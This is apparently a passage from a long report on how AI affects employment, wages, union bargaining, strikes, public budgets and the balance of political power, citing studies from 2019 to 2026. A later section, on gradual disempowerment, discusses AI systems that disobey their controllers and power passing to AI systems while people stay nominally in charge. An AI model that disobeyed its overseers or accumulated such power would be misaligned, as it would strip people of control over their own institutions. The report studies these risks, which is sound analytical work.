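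Their best evidence that AI is the cause comes from how people use Anthropic's Claude in each occupation. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but not where they mostly use it for help with their own work. This finding relies on one company's chat logs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, cites research showing that such logs skew toward generic tasks like editing and programming.

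The timing also makes AI's role uncertain. Other researchers have found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, but ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a study by Tucker that found less early-career hiring in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though some of that trend may have started earlier. Something besides AI was probably already hurting these workers. It is harder to explain why the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

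The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration. Graduates who can't find office jobs might go into those sectors, so the ADP records may understate reallocation.

### Lower pay or no job?

If AI were keeping large numbers of recent graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise relative to either older graduates or young people without a degree. They used the government's household survey for June to August 2026, when many new graduates are looking for work. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate,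 but that broader measure hadn't risen significantly either.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

The two results are compatible. A marketing graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, and the worst-affected majors may be too small a group to move the average for all graduates. Reallocation worked for those who moved in the sense that they found jobs, but the jobs paid less, a loss that unemployment figures would not show.

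### Danish firms that adopted AI

American studies mostly infer AI's effects from the tasks an occupation involves. Denmark has records of which firms use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from the Danish central bank (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler 2026), combines these records with a register of every wage payment in the country and compares each firm's employment with the path it was already on.

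Employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 fell further below its earlier trend than employment at other firms, by 6 percent after two years and 11 percent by late 2025. Employment in exposed occupations fell 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. As in the ADP data, firms hired fewer people rather than laying more off, and wages didn't change. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers.

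Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, noted that total Danish employment showed no clear effect. She took this to suggest that people whom firms using AI would otherwise have hired had found work elsewhere, as Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports. Total employment is weak evidence of such reallocation. Bonin and colleagues find that the shrinking firms employ too few people to affect the national total, so it would have looked much the same if those people had found no work.

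If they did find work at firms that don't use AI, the 11 percent figure overstates the jobs lost, because part of the gap would come from the comparison firms hiring them. The firms that adopted AI may also have planned to hire less anyway. Industries exposed to AI did lose jobs in Denmark, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to AI adoption.

### People who lost their jobs

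Goldman economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. For comparison, a Labor Department survey found that 7.4 million people lost jobs involuntarily from 2023 through 2025, or about 200,000 a month.

The 208,000 figure could be too low or too high. It includes only announced layoffs that the company attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, the kinds of change the Danish and ADP evidence points to. But a company might also name AI because it sounds better than falling sales, or because it is cutting staff to pay for computing. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm keeps its own tally, said in April that companies were moving the money for these jobs to AI whether or not AI was doing the work.

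Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are too erratic to measure the effect of a technology that spreads steadily. In Challenger's tally, employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October, about one-thirtieth as many.

A better approach is to track what happened to people after they lost AI-exposed jobs, whatever reason the employer gave. Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei did this with a government survey of more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people displaced from these jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The extra delay in returning to full-time work was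 about five weeks for those aged 35 or over and three weeks for younger people.

Workers who lost jobs exposed to AI tended to find new jobs that were also exposed, so they could lose their jobs again for the same reason. Moving from one bank's accounts department to another's, for example, differs from the reallocation that followed the mechanization of farming, when workers moved into other industries.

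The one-year result warrants caution. The survey recorded people's situation in January 2026, when anyone laid off during 2025 had been out of work for about a year at most, so the estimate must depend on a small group laid off at the start of that year. Weak office hiring would also lengthen these workers' job searches, even if AI had nothing to do with it.

Among all displaced workers, whether or not AI affected their jobs, pay losses have become more common. Of those who lost a long-held full-time job between 2023 and 2025 and then found another full-time job, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey. That survey covered 2021 through 2023, when employers were unusually short of workers, so some of the decline would likely have happened without AI.

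### Where employers added jobs

Health care added an average of 30,000 jobs a month in the year to October 2026, about 45 percent of net job growth in the United States. Health care and social care together had only about 14 to 15 percent of all jobs in 2025, according to Haver Analytics. At first sight, this looks like the shift that Baumol's model predicts, in which employment moves into services with slow productivity growth.

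AI is unlikely to have caused the growth in health care jobs so far. Most of these jobs require training, so an analyst who lost her job last spring hasn't had time to become a nurse. AI could instead have raised demand for care by making people richer, but average hourly pay after inflation fell slightly over the year to mid-2026. Aging and treatment backlogs are a simpler explanation.

Interest rates better explain why other sectors added so few jobs. High rates can lead a company to postpone a new office, but they lead few people to postpone a hip operation. In finance, the effects of AI and interest rates are hard to separate. The sector is highly exposed to AI and has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025. But in November lenders lost more jobs than the sector's net loss, and high rates also hurt lending.

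Construction is the clearest case of AI moving workers between sectors, although AI does this by creating demand for construction workers. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centers employs 319,000 more people than it would have if it had followed the wider construction trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in its June estimate. In November, specialist contractors for nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs while total employment slipped. These jobs last only as long as companies keep building, and the data don't show that former office workers are filling them.

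### Which explanations remain

The data are clear enough to reject rapid mass displacement before the end of 2026. Unemployment among graduates could not have fallen to 2.4 percent if millions of office workers had lost their jobs and stayed unemployed. The evidence that AI has had no effect on jobs is much weaker. Danish firms that use AI hire fewer people, and in the United States the gap for young workers has widened for more than three years.

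Early reallocation is hard to distinguish from a weak market for office workers in which AI plays only a small part. Either would mean fewer white-collar jobs and more jobs elsewhere. Pay data could help separate the two, but neither ADP's records nor Denmark's show any response in pay. Demand may have barely changed, or employers may be slow to adjust pay.

Researchers could learn more by following people instead of counting jobs. Denmark's register records every wage payment, so they could track where people who would normally have joined firms that now use AI, such as new graduates in particular subjects, work and what they earn. If most found similarly paid jobs in occupations that AI barely affects, that would support Krogstrup's reading. In the United States, the next survey of displaced workers will show what happened to people laid off in 2025 over a much longer period.

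The recovery from a recession might also help separate the explanations. According to Zhao's account of the Goldman research, automation has disrupted jobs more when the economy was weak, so layoffs would rise during the recession whether the main cause was AI or falling demand. Once sales picked up, firms would start hiring junior analysts and programmers again if demand had been the problem, but those jobs might not come back if AI had taken over the work.

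## What automation does to workers' bargaining power

Payroll records don't yet show any effect of AI on pay. But AI could hold wages down without replacing anyone, because pay depends partly on how well a worker and her employer could each manage without the other.

### Bargaining under the threat of replacement

Suppose a worker produces $50 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere. She won't accept less than $20 and her employer won't pay more than $50, so there is a surplus of $30 to divide. If they split it equally, she earns $35. More generally,

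wage = worker's alternative + worker's share of surplus × (most the employer would pay − worker's alternative)

Now suppose AI could do the same work for $30. The employer would pay her at most $30, so the surplus would shrink to $10 and her wage would fall to $25, although she would keep her job and produce as much as before. Becoming more productive would no longer raise her wage. If her output rose to $80 an hour, she would earn $50 without the AI alternative, but only $25 if AI could match that output for $30.

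Other employers can use the same AI, so it may also lower what she could earn elsewhere.

| Situation | Worker's alternative | Most the employer would pay | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $20 | $50 | $35 |
| AI can do her work for $30 | $20 | $30 | $25 |
| Other jobs also pay less | $10 | $30 | $20 |
| AI's cost falls to $15 | $10 | $15 | $12.50 |
| AI's cost falls to $8 | $10 | $8 | No deal |

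In the last row, no wage is acceptable to both the worker and her employer, so the employer replaces her. In the earlier rows, accepting lower pay protects her job. But in the model from *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), wages close to the cost of AI can cause consumer demand to collapse even if people keep their jobs.

In Restrepo's model, competition between employers raises pay to the full cost of replacing the worker. The worker in this example gets less because she can't easily find another employer who would pay the full $30. The example also assumes that a threat to replace her affects her wage even if the employer would lose by carrying it out. If only credible threats count, her wage stops falling at $30, because at any lower wage the employer would rather keep her.

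### Evidence from wages and unions

Economists studied automation's effect on workers' bargaining power before employers had today's AI. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) combined an American household survey with an index of how easily jobs could be automated. The threat of automation lowered wages even when employers did not automate, and experience in a threatened occupation raised pay less than experience in a less threatened one.

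*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) finds that the threat of automation has a very small effect on wages. In the paper's model, a firm that can't fill a job may automate it, and having that option strengthens the firm's position in wage talks. The option also makes creating jobs more worthwhile, so the threat can hold wages down and increase hiring at once. In data on 12 American industries from 1985 to 2019, a 1 percent increase in the paper's measure of the threat was associated with wages 0.002 percent lower in the same quarter. If the increase lasted, the estimates imply that the effect would build up to about 0.1 percent. This result was only weakly significant, and it lost significance when Leduc and Liu controlled for union membership.

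Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, measured employers' power directly by comparing what workers in German manufacturing earned with what they added to revenue. Between 1998 and 2018, exposure to industrial robots had no significant effect on this gap overall, but the gap widened for workers with routine tasks in East German districts with low union coverage. For such a worker starting at the national average, one more robot per 1,000 workers would have reduced pay from about 77 to 75 cents for each euro the worker added to revenue. Where union coverage was high, the estimated effect was about a tenth as large and not significant. The difference is suggestive, but Byambasuren tested 12 combinations of region, union coverage and type of work, and one of them could show an effect by chance.

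The German result suggests that unions protect workers from the threat of automation, whereas Arnoud found that the threat lowered American wages more where unions were stronger. Both are possible. If a union wins 80 percent of the surplus in the example, the worker earns $44 without AI and $28 with it. She loses $16, compared with $10 under an equal split, but still earns more than she would under that split. In Germany, unions often bargain for a whole industry in a region, which may prevent a single plant from using the threat of robots to cut pay.

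The threat of automation can even raise some wages. Byambasuren cites research on American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. When motor trucks first appeared, young people avoided the occupation, and those who still entered it earned more.

Holding wages up may reduce employment. An OECD working paper, *Automation and occupational wage trends*, estimates that if American union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, pay in highly routine occupations might have kept up with pay in low-wage ones until 2015. It also finds that such gains may increasingly come with fewer jobs in automatable occupations. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that young workers' relative employment in exposed jobs fell by about 6 percentage points more where union density was above the median. Unions may not be the reason, since heavily unionized labor markets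 differ from others in many ways.

### Workers who hold an essential task

Automation gives some workers more bargaining power. Suppose a plant earns $100 an hour after its other costs but can't run without a safety inspector, who could earn $20 elsewhere. If nobody else can do her job, and she and the plant equally split the $80 above what she could earn elsewhere, she gets $60. If AI then makes the rest of the plant productive enough to earn $400 an hour, an equal split of the $380 above her outside pay gives her $210 for the same work.

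But a worker who does an essential task can still be replaced. If another inspector would do the job for $40, the employer will pay her at most $40, and she gets $30, however much the plant earns. Inspectors can recover their power by bargaining together, because the plant can't replace all of them. But once AI can do inspections for $30, even a union of every inspector has little bargaining power, and pay in the example drops from $210 to $25.

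High pay also gives the employer more reason to automate the task. A machine that costs $30 an hour saves $180 an hour if the inspector earns $210, but only $30 if she earns $60. Her bargaining power can also discourage other investment. Suppose improvements that raise the plant's earnings by $300 an hour cost the equivalent of $200 an hour, which the owner has to commit before negotiating her pay. She would get $150 of the extra earnings, so the owner would lose $50 an hour on the improvements.

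### Necessity created by law or contract

A plant may need an inspector because no machine can do the work, or because the law requires a person to sign the report. The first reason disappears when engineers automate the task, but the second remains until lawmakers change the rule, so until then the inspector can still earn $210 even if AI could do her work for $30. Licensing has the same effect if only licensed people may do a task, and so does a union contract that reserves work for people, at least until it expires.

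Protection is much weaker when it covers only one company. Suppose the worker in the first example has a contract that forbids her employer to replace her, but rival companies use AI and sell the output of an hour's work for $30 instead of $50. Her employer has to match their price, so it can't pay her more than $30 an hour. With an equal split she earns $25, the same as if she had no protection. To keep wages up, a rule has to cover most of the companies that compete for the same customers.

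In 2023, Hollywood's writers bargained with an alliance of the major producers. After a strike of nearly five months, the producers agreed that AI-generated text could not reduce a writer's credit or pay, and that they could not require writers to use AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes these terms along with the actors' agreement, which requires consent and payment for digital replicas. The writers' contract didn't settle whether studios may train AI on writers' work, which *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) identifies as a large gap. Writers' work could therefore help build AI that weakens their position in a later negotiation.

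American dockworkers had bargaining power because cargo could not move without them. In October 2024 their union shut down ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years. Automation remained in dispute until January 2025, when the two sides reached a deal that allowed new equipment but protected existing jobs. The dockworkers secured those protections by using their ability to stop cargo, which automation could eventually take away.

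Disputes in 2026 show how hard it is to decide which tasks a contract should cover. Journalists at the Seattle Times picketed on September 30. Kaste (2026) reports in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* that the company had already agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, but the union wanted to protect copy editors and photographers too. If AI takes over their work, fewer people will be left in the newsroom to defend the reporters' contract.

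A union can also lose members without layoffs. The union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University says AI is shrinking its workforce through "passive automation" (Deminne, 2026, *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*). The union has a stake in the dispute, but its account fits the Danish and American evidence that employers adjust by hiring less. A ban on layoffs would not stop this decline, so the union would need a minimum staffing level or a rule about filling vacancies.

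Few unions have an agreement on AI so far. In a European survey of unions in service industries, 20 percent had one that covered a company or a whole sector, and 42 percent were in talks. The 2026 paper that describes the gap in the writers' contract cites this survey.

### When work continues during a strike

Unions win such agreements partly because strikes are expensive for employers. AI can make strikes less expensive long before it can permanently replace the strikers.

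Suppose a company sells $10,000 worth of services a day and pays $6,000 in wages, with no other costs. A strike that stops all work costs the company its $4,000 daily profit, while the workers lose $6,000 in pay. If managers using AI can keep a quarter of sales going, the strike costs the company only $1,500 a day. If they can keep 40 percent going, the company takes in $4,000 and pays no wages, so it earns as much as before the strike, while the workers still lose $6,000 a day.

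During a strike, a company can postpone training, planning and new projects for a few weeks and have AI do only what customers need immediately. A company that could run like this forever would have little reason to employ the workers at all. Managers also learn from the strike which work they can do without.

Employers already use technology against strikes and organizing drives. In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They found 19 instances of technology-aided strikebreaking, or "scabbing", spread across all three campaigns. They didn't seek out the employers' accounts, and one of them had helped organize the Boston University campaign. The study documents the tactic but doesn't measure how many strikes have failed because of it.

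Strikes will remain powerful where the work is urgent and machines can't do it. Nurses and electricians could therefore keep this power longer than bookkeepers or programmers. But if many displaced office workers retrain for those jobs, employers will find it easier to hire replacements. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) presents a model of individual and collective bargaining in which a surplus of job seekers weakens labor in this way.

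### Do institutions matter more than technology?

The Economic Policy Institute, an American research group that favors stronger unions, thinks the debate about AI distracts from the real problem, workers' weak bargaining power. Its economists argue in a 2024 report that technology mostly determines how much an economy can produce, while the balance of power between employers and workers determines who gets it. Changing jobs is hard for workers, who may have to rearrange child care, commutes and health insurance. Employers can therefore pay them less than they add to output, though unions, minimum wages and low unemployment limit the gap.

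The institute's best historical example is the late 1990s, when the internet spread quickly and productivity growth accelerated, yet most workers' wages rose because unemployment was low. It also finds that employment has shifted between occupations more slowly in recent decades. About 13 percent shifted in the 1970s, compared with a rate of 6 percent per decade from 2010 to 2015.

In trucking, the same device can serve employers or workers. Companies first installed electronic "black boxes" to check that drivers took enough rest. Many now use them to pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. The boxes could also prove that a driver had waited for hours at a port and deserved pay for it. The institute expects that if employers had tried to impose the boxes in the 1950s, the Teamsters, then a much stronger drivers' union, would have refused.

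That is probably right, but the Teamsters could have refused because trucks didn't move without drivers. A black box changes how closely an employer can watch a driver, while a self-driving truck removes the need for a driver. The 1990s are a limited precedent for the same reason, since employers who wanted to expand still had to hire people. Institutions can determine how workers and employers divide a surplus, but they can't preserve that surplus if a machine does the work for less than the worker could live on.

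The Economic Policy Institute's view depends on AI being similar to earlier technologies. Its paper *In the age of AI* finds no compelling evidence that AI will affect labor markets very differently, and low unemployment so far supports this. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, however, about 13 percent of all jobs disappear in three and a half years, roughly the share that used to shift between occupations in a decade.

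Its proposals would still help in many cases. Better unemployment insurance, for instance, raises what workers can fall back on. If it raised the first worker's alternative from $20 to $28 while AI cost $30, her wage would rise from $25 to $29. But if it raised her alternative above $30, her employer would switch to AI. She would then have no job, and her income would depend on the government continuing to pay the higher benefit.

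*AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) also recommends stronger unions, especially in the white-collar fields that AI is likely to disrupt. Office workers can bargain for lasting protections only while employers still need their labor.

Some workers may be able to withhold information as well as labor. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain together over the information that AI developers use. Because information is so cheap to copy, someone who sells it alone in a competitive market can charge almost nothing. A large coalition could demand payment or limits on how developers use its members' work, though it might need protection from antitrust law. Its power would come mainly from new material, since members can't take back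 what developers have already copied. That power would fade if developers no longer needed the members' work.

In a May 2026 webinar, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) described its level of alarm about AI as "pretty low", but said that if labor did lose its value, "ownership has to be redistributed". Shareholders receive dividends whether or not a company needs their work. Workers would have a better chance of winning a stake in companies while they can still stop production.

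## Who controls AI when states depend less on human work

Just as a company loses money when its workers strike, a government would not last long if its citizens stopped working, paying taxes and serving in the army. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states' dependence on their citizens may have done more than elections to keep them responsive to ordinary people. They think AI could weaken this dependence little by little, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans a coup, and they call the result gradual disempowerment.

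The argument starts from a state's need for people to produce things, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, police and officials. This need gives people leverage. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to pay for schools. If it wants a loyal army, it can't treat soldiers' families too badly, and collecting taxes is much cheaper when most people pay willingly. Kulveit and colleagues think such pressures helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies.

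If AI does most of the work, taxes on AI profits can replace taxes on wages, and machines can do much of the policing, fighting and paperwork. The government then loses less by ignoring its citizens. A ministry may automate simply to save money, and a country may automate its army because its rivals do. Laws and budgets could drift away from what people want even if elections continue. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of that money on lobbying, so workers can lose political influence as well as income.

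People could lose influence in this way while becoming richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI systems outcompete them for these resources.

The hardest step to establish is that a state will treat people worse if it needs them less. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, who produce little, because retired people vote and workers expect to grow old. But no country has had a population that was mostly unnecessary to both its economy and its army, so nobody knows how well votes alone would protect such a population.

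### Why elites have shared power

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models an earlier bargain between rulers and the people they ruled. In the nineteenth century, elites in Britain and other Western countries gave the vote to poorer people, who then used it to redistribute income. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elites did this because they feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise of redistribution.

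Suppose nine in ten people earn $10,000 a year and the rest earn $110,000, so the average is $20,000. The highest workable tax is 30 percent. If the government shares the revenue equally, a poor person's income rises to $13,000. A revolution would destroy 46 percent of the economy, but the poor would take everything that was left, or $12,000 each. The rich can therefore prevent a revolution by redistributing, as long as the poor expect the payments to continue.

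The poor have reason to doubt this, because they can organize a revolt only in some years and the elite has no reason to pay in the others. If the threat arises one year in ten, temporary payments bring their average income to only $10,300, so they would do better to revolt while they can. The vote solves this problem, because a poor majority can then set the tax every year. If the poor could threaten a revolt nine years in ten, temporary payments would bring their average income to $12,700 and the elite could keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

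The elite can also use force. Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, concludes that elites may have to create democracy when repression is costly enough and nobody believes their promises. In the example, democracy costs each rich person $27,000 a year ($33,000 in tax minus $6,000 in payments received). If an army able to prevent revolution costs $40,000 per rich person, sharing power is cheaper. If machines can do the same job for $15,000, repression is cheaper. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Democratization or Repression?* points out that a small concession may not work, because people may see it as weakness and demand more.

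In this model, people's leverage comes from their ability to revolt, not from their work, so unemployment alone wouldn't remove it. AI could make revolt more tempting. If it doubled the incomes of the rich and left those of the poor unchanged, the same revolution would give each poor person $18,600, compared with $16,300 from the vote. A richer elite would therefore be in more danger unless it could also suppress revolts cheaply.

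AI may well make repression cheaper. Boix (2021) explains in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that dictators usually don't know who really supports them. Surveillance lets them find opponents early and repress only those people, which costs less and provokes less anger than repressing everyone. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017. Opposition movements can use digital technology too, but Boix finds little evidence that it has helped them replace authoritarian governments with democracies.

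The model explains how people won the vote better than it predicts whether they could lose it, because it assumes that an elite can't take voting rights back. Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably helped extend the vote, especially to women. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) adds an economic motive, since secure property rights encourage people to invest. That motive would weaken too if machines made most people's investments in farms, shops and skills unimportant to the elite.

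### Owners, governments or AI systems

"Losing control" can mean that power passes to a few owners, to governments or to the AI systems themselves. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) focuses mainly on the people in charge of AI. It describes a future in which a few companies supply much of the world's cognitive labor and can punish a country by cutting off its access, much as a union can stop a factory. Elites who no longer needed workers would have a reason to undo public education and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe. Ownership would become this concentrated only if the leading companies kept competitors from catching up.

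He thinks governments might absorb these companies into the security state, because AI has so many military uses. The same small group could then control the economy, surveillance and armed force. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will instead make dictatorships less secure. Its reasons are that threats of prison and appeals to loyalty don't work on autonomous AI agents, and that automation would leave the regime with many unneeded and angry citizens.

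Which of these is right depends on how well people can control AI. If AI systems often disobey, a dictator would be foolish to give them weapons. If developers make them reliably obedient, a dictator gets police who never refuse an order. The better people can control AI, the more it matters who gives the instructions.

Power could also pass to AI systems while people remain legally in charge. Kulveit and colleagues expect managers and officials to delegate more decisions over time, because AI decides faster and those who check everything fall behind. A minister who can't understand a draft law without asking another AI system can still reject it, but has little basis for doing so. In his discussion with Patel, Trammell said that reserving work such as legislating and judging for people would probably be temporary, because more efficient AI-run political systems would tend to outcompete the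 others. This is speculation about a distant future, since no country has tried such a system.

A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. Breaking up the largest AI companies would spread ownership, but stronger competition could push companies to delegate more to AI. Nationalizing the largest companies would remove their private owners but give a future dictator more to seize. For governments' own use of AI, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends that emergency systems shut down automatically after a fixed period and that independent boards have the power to withdraw permission to use AI. Those limits would work only if the government still obeyed the courts.

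### What oil-rich states show

Some governments already depend less on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded largely by income such as oil revenue. The theory is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the army and other important groups, so citizens have less power to demand a say. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a partial preview of a government funded by AI.

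Researchers disagree about whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign of a political resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they classed only eight as possibly cursed.

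*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that the effect appeared around 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the income from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or negotiated better contracts, and the money went to them. After 1980, countries that produced less than $100 of oil per person a year became democratic at more than twice the rate of the rest. With a threshold of $500, the ratio was five to one. Most of Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries became somewhat more democratic, but Andersen and Ross point out that countries without much oil progressed far more.

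Andersen and Ross's account is convincing because the effect appeared when rulers began to receive the money. But it concerns autocracies that stayed autocratic, not democracies that collapsed. The United States and Canada have remained democracies while producing large amounts of oil. Brooks and Kurtz write in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* that some researchers think resource wealth stabilizes whatever regime a country already has, and that the field may be further from agreement than it was a decade earlier.

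The comparison between AI and oil is too gloomy in some ways and too reassuring in others. A government can seize oil because it stays in the ground, but an AI company can move its software and profits abroad. If companies keep most of the income from AI, the situation will look more like the oil industry before 1970, and the greater danger will come from private owners. Citizens of rich democracies also already have votes, parties and courts, which people in many oil states never had. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials. If AI could replace them too, it would remove a limit on rulers' power that oil wealth leaves in place.

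### Votes, courts and property rights

The main reply to these worries is that rights don't depend on a person's market value. Someone whose work is worth nothing can still vote, sue the government, and own her house. Boix argues that elections can correct the damage, because politicians who ignore widespread losses risk defeat. He counts 69 democratic collapses between 1800 and 2007, none in a country with income per person above $10,000 (in 1996 dollars). This record is encouraging but isn't conclusive, because the rich democracies it covers all needed their people's work.

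Voters react strongly to unemployment. Imas told Patel, citing the political scientist Andy Hall, that a rise of two percentage points completely changes the political mood. Imas thinks governments would act quickly if many people lost their jobs at once, as they did during the pandemic. He is more worried about a slow drift into lower-paid work, which never becomes an emergency. But unemployment can also turn voters against democracy. Dorrell notes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that German unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, the year Hitler took power.

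Elections also protect people less if money determines what politicians do. Boix reports that the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012. Bell and Korinek warn of a vicious circle in which inequality gives the rich more political influence, and weakened democracies then do less to reduce it. AI could also make persuasion cheaper. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a model in which a single elite that needs majority support has an incentive to divide the public, and does so faster when persuasion costs less. With two competing elites, cheaper persuasion can either increase or reduce polarization.

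Politicians have begun to discuss AI and work, but they say very little about replacing lost income. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analyzed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, using a language model to find and classify those about AI and work. Even in 2026, these speeches made up less than 1 percent of the total. The table shows which responses politicians mentioned.

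| Response to AI's effects on work | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Support adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict AI | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate people for losses | 2.3% |

Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly described AI as an opportunity. Radical-right parties did too, although earlier research found that workers threatened by automation are more likely to vote for them. Social democrats saw threats and opportunities about equally but still leaned toward adoption. Greens were evenly split between supporting and restricting AI, and only the radical left mainly wanted restrictions. Parties in government were more favorable to AI than parties in opposition.

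These figures don't show that parliaments would refuse to help. Few people had lost jobs to AI in these years, and unemployment insurance already covers some losses without a new law. Restrictions on AI could also reduce the need for compensation. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers. But if job losses came quickly, most parties would have to work out a policy on lost income in the middle of a crisis.

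### Budgets that rely on taxing work

Governments would also have to fund compensation while their revenue from taxes on employment was shrinking. Dorrell reports that these taxes provided just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. Governments generally tax income from capital less heavily than income from work, so their revenue falls relative to the size of the economy when income moves from workers to owners.

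Suppose a country taxes labor income at 35 percent and capital income at 20 percent. With a labor share of 60 percent, these taxes raise 29 percent of GDP (0.35 × 60 + 0.20 × 40). If the labor share falls to 45 percent, they raise 26.75 percent. If it falls to zero, they raise 20 percent, and the economy would have to be 45 percent larger for the government to collect as much money as before. Pensions and hospitals would probably cost more by then.

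*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how automation would affect public budgets in the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over tasks worth 5 percent of the total in private business and 2.5 percent in public services, and each automated task initially costs 20 percent less. The economy grows by 12 percent. If public services expand as much as people want, the budget deficit (before interest on debt) still rises by nearly 1 percent of the economy's output. Tax revenue grows, but more slowly than the economy.

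Public services also become relatively more expensive, because wages rise and services such as schools and hospitals use a lot of labor. This effect, which Baumol predicted, adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the deficit. Almost all of the increase in the deficit comes from the tax system. The deficit rises less than a third as much in Luxembourg and the Netherlands as in Slovakia and Greece, mainly because countries differ in how much more heavily they tax labor than capital.

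Governments could avoid the deficit by providing fewer public services than people want. In the main scenario, people want 11.3 percent more public services, and existing taxes can pay for 7.3 percent more. If services didn't grow, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 percent of output. The deficit is manageable in this scenario, but the scenario is mild and leaves out any rise in unemployment. Bastani and colleagues also find that if foreigners own the new capital, the deficit grows even when public services stay the same, because much of the income leaves the country before the government can tax it.

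### Cash payments or ownership

If wages can no longer support most people, a government can send them money or give them capital. Imas worries that people who relied on a basic income alone would depend on whoever was in power for their basic needs, whereas they can now earn income from their own labor. Universal basic capital would instead give everyone shares, with the same property rights that other shareholders have.

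A government can let a cash payment fall behind economic growth without voting to cut it, by raising it only in line with prices while the economy grows faster. Bastani and colleagues find that tying benefits to prices or wages in this way would save European governments more than enough to cover the extra deficit, at the expense of the people who live on benefits.

Suppose average income is $80,000 per person, 40 percent of it goes to capital, and everyone has an equal stake in a fund that owns a fifth of all capital. If the fund pays out everything it earns, each person gets $6,400 a year. If AI doubles average income and raises capital's share to 80 percent, the payment rises to $25,600 without any new law. A cash benefit that started at $6,400 and rose only with prices would still be worth $6,400 in today's money.

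Building such a fund takes time. If capital is worth three and a half years of GDP, a fifth of it costs 70 percent of a year's GDP. A government that spent 2 percent of GDP a year on shares would need 35 years, or about 21 if it reinvested returns of 5 percent and GDP stayed the same. Imas expects countries to combine several policies, because shares would do little for someone who loses her job in six months. Bell and Korinek add that governments shouldn't make benefits conditional on working if there is too little work.

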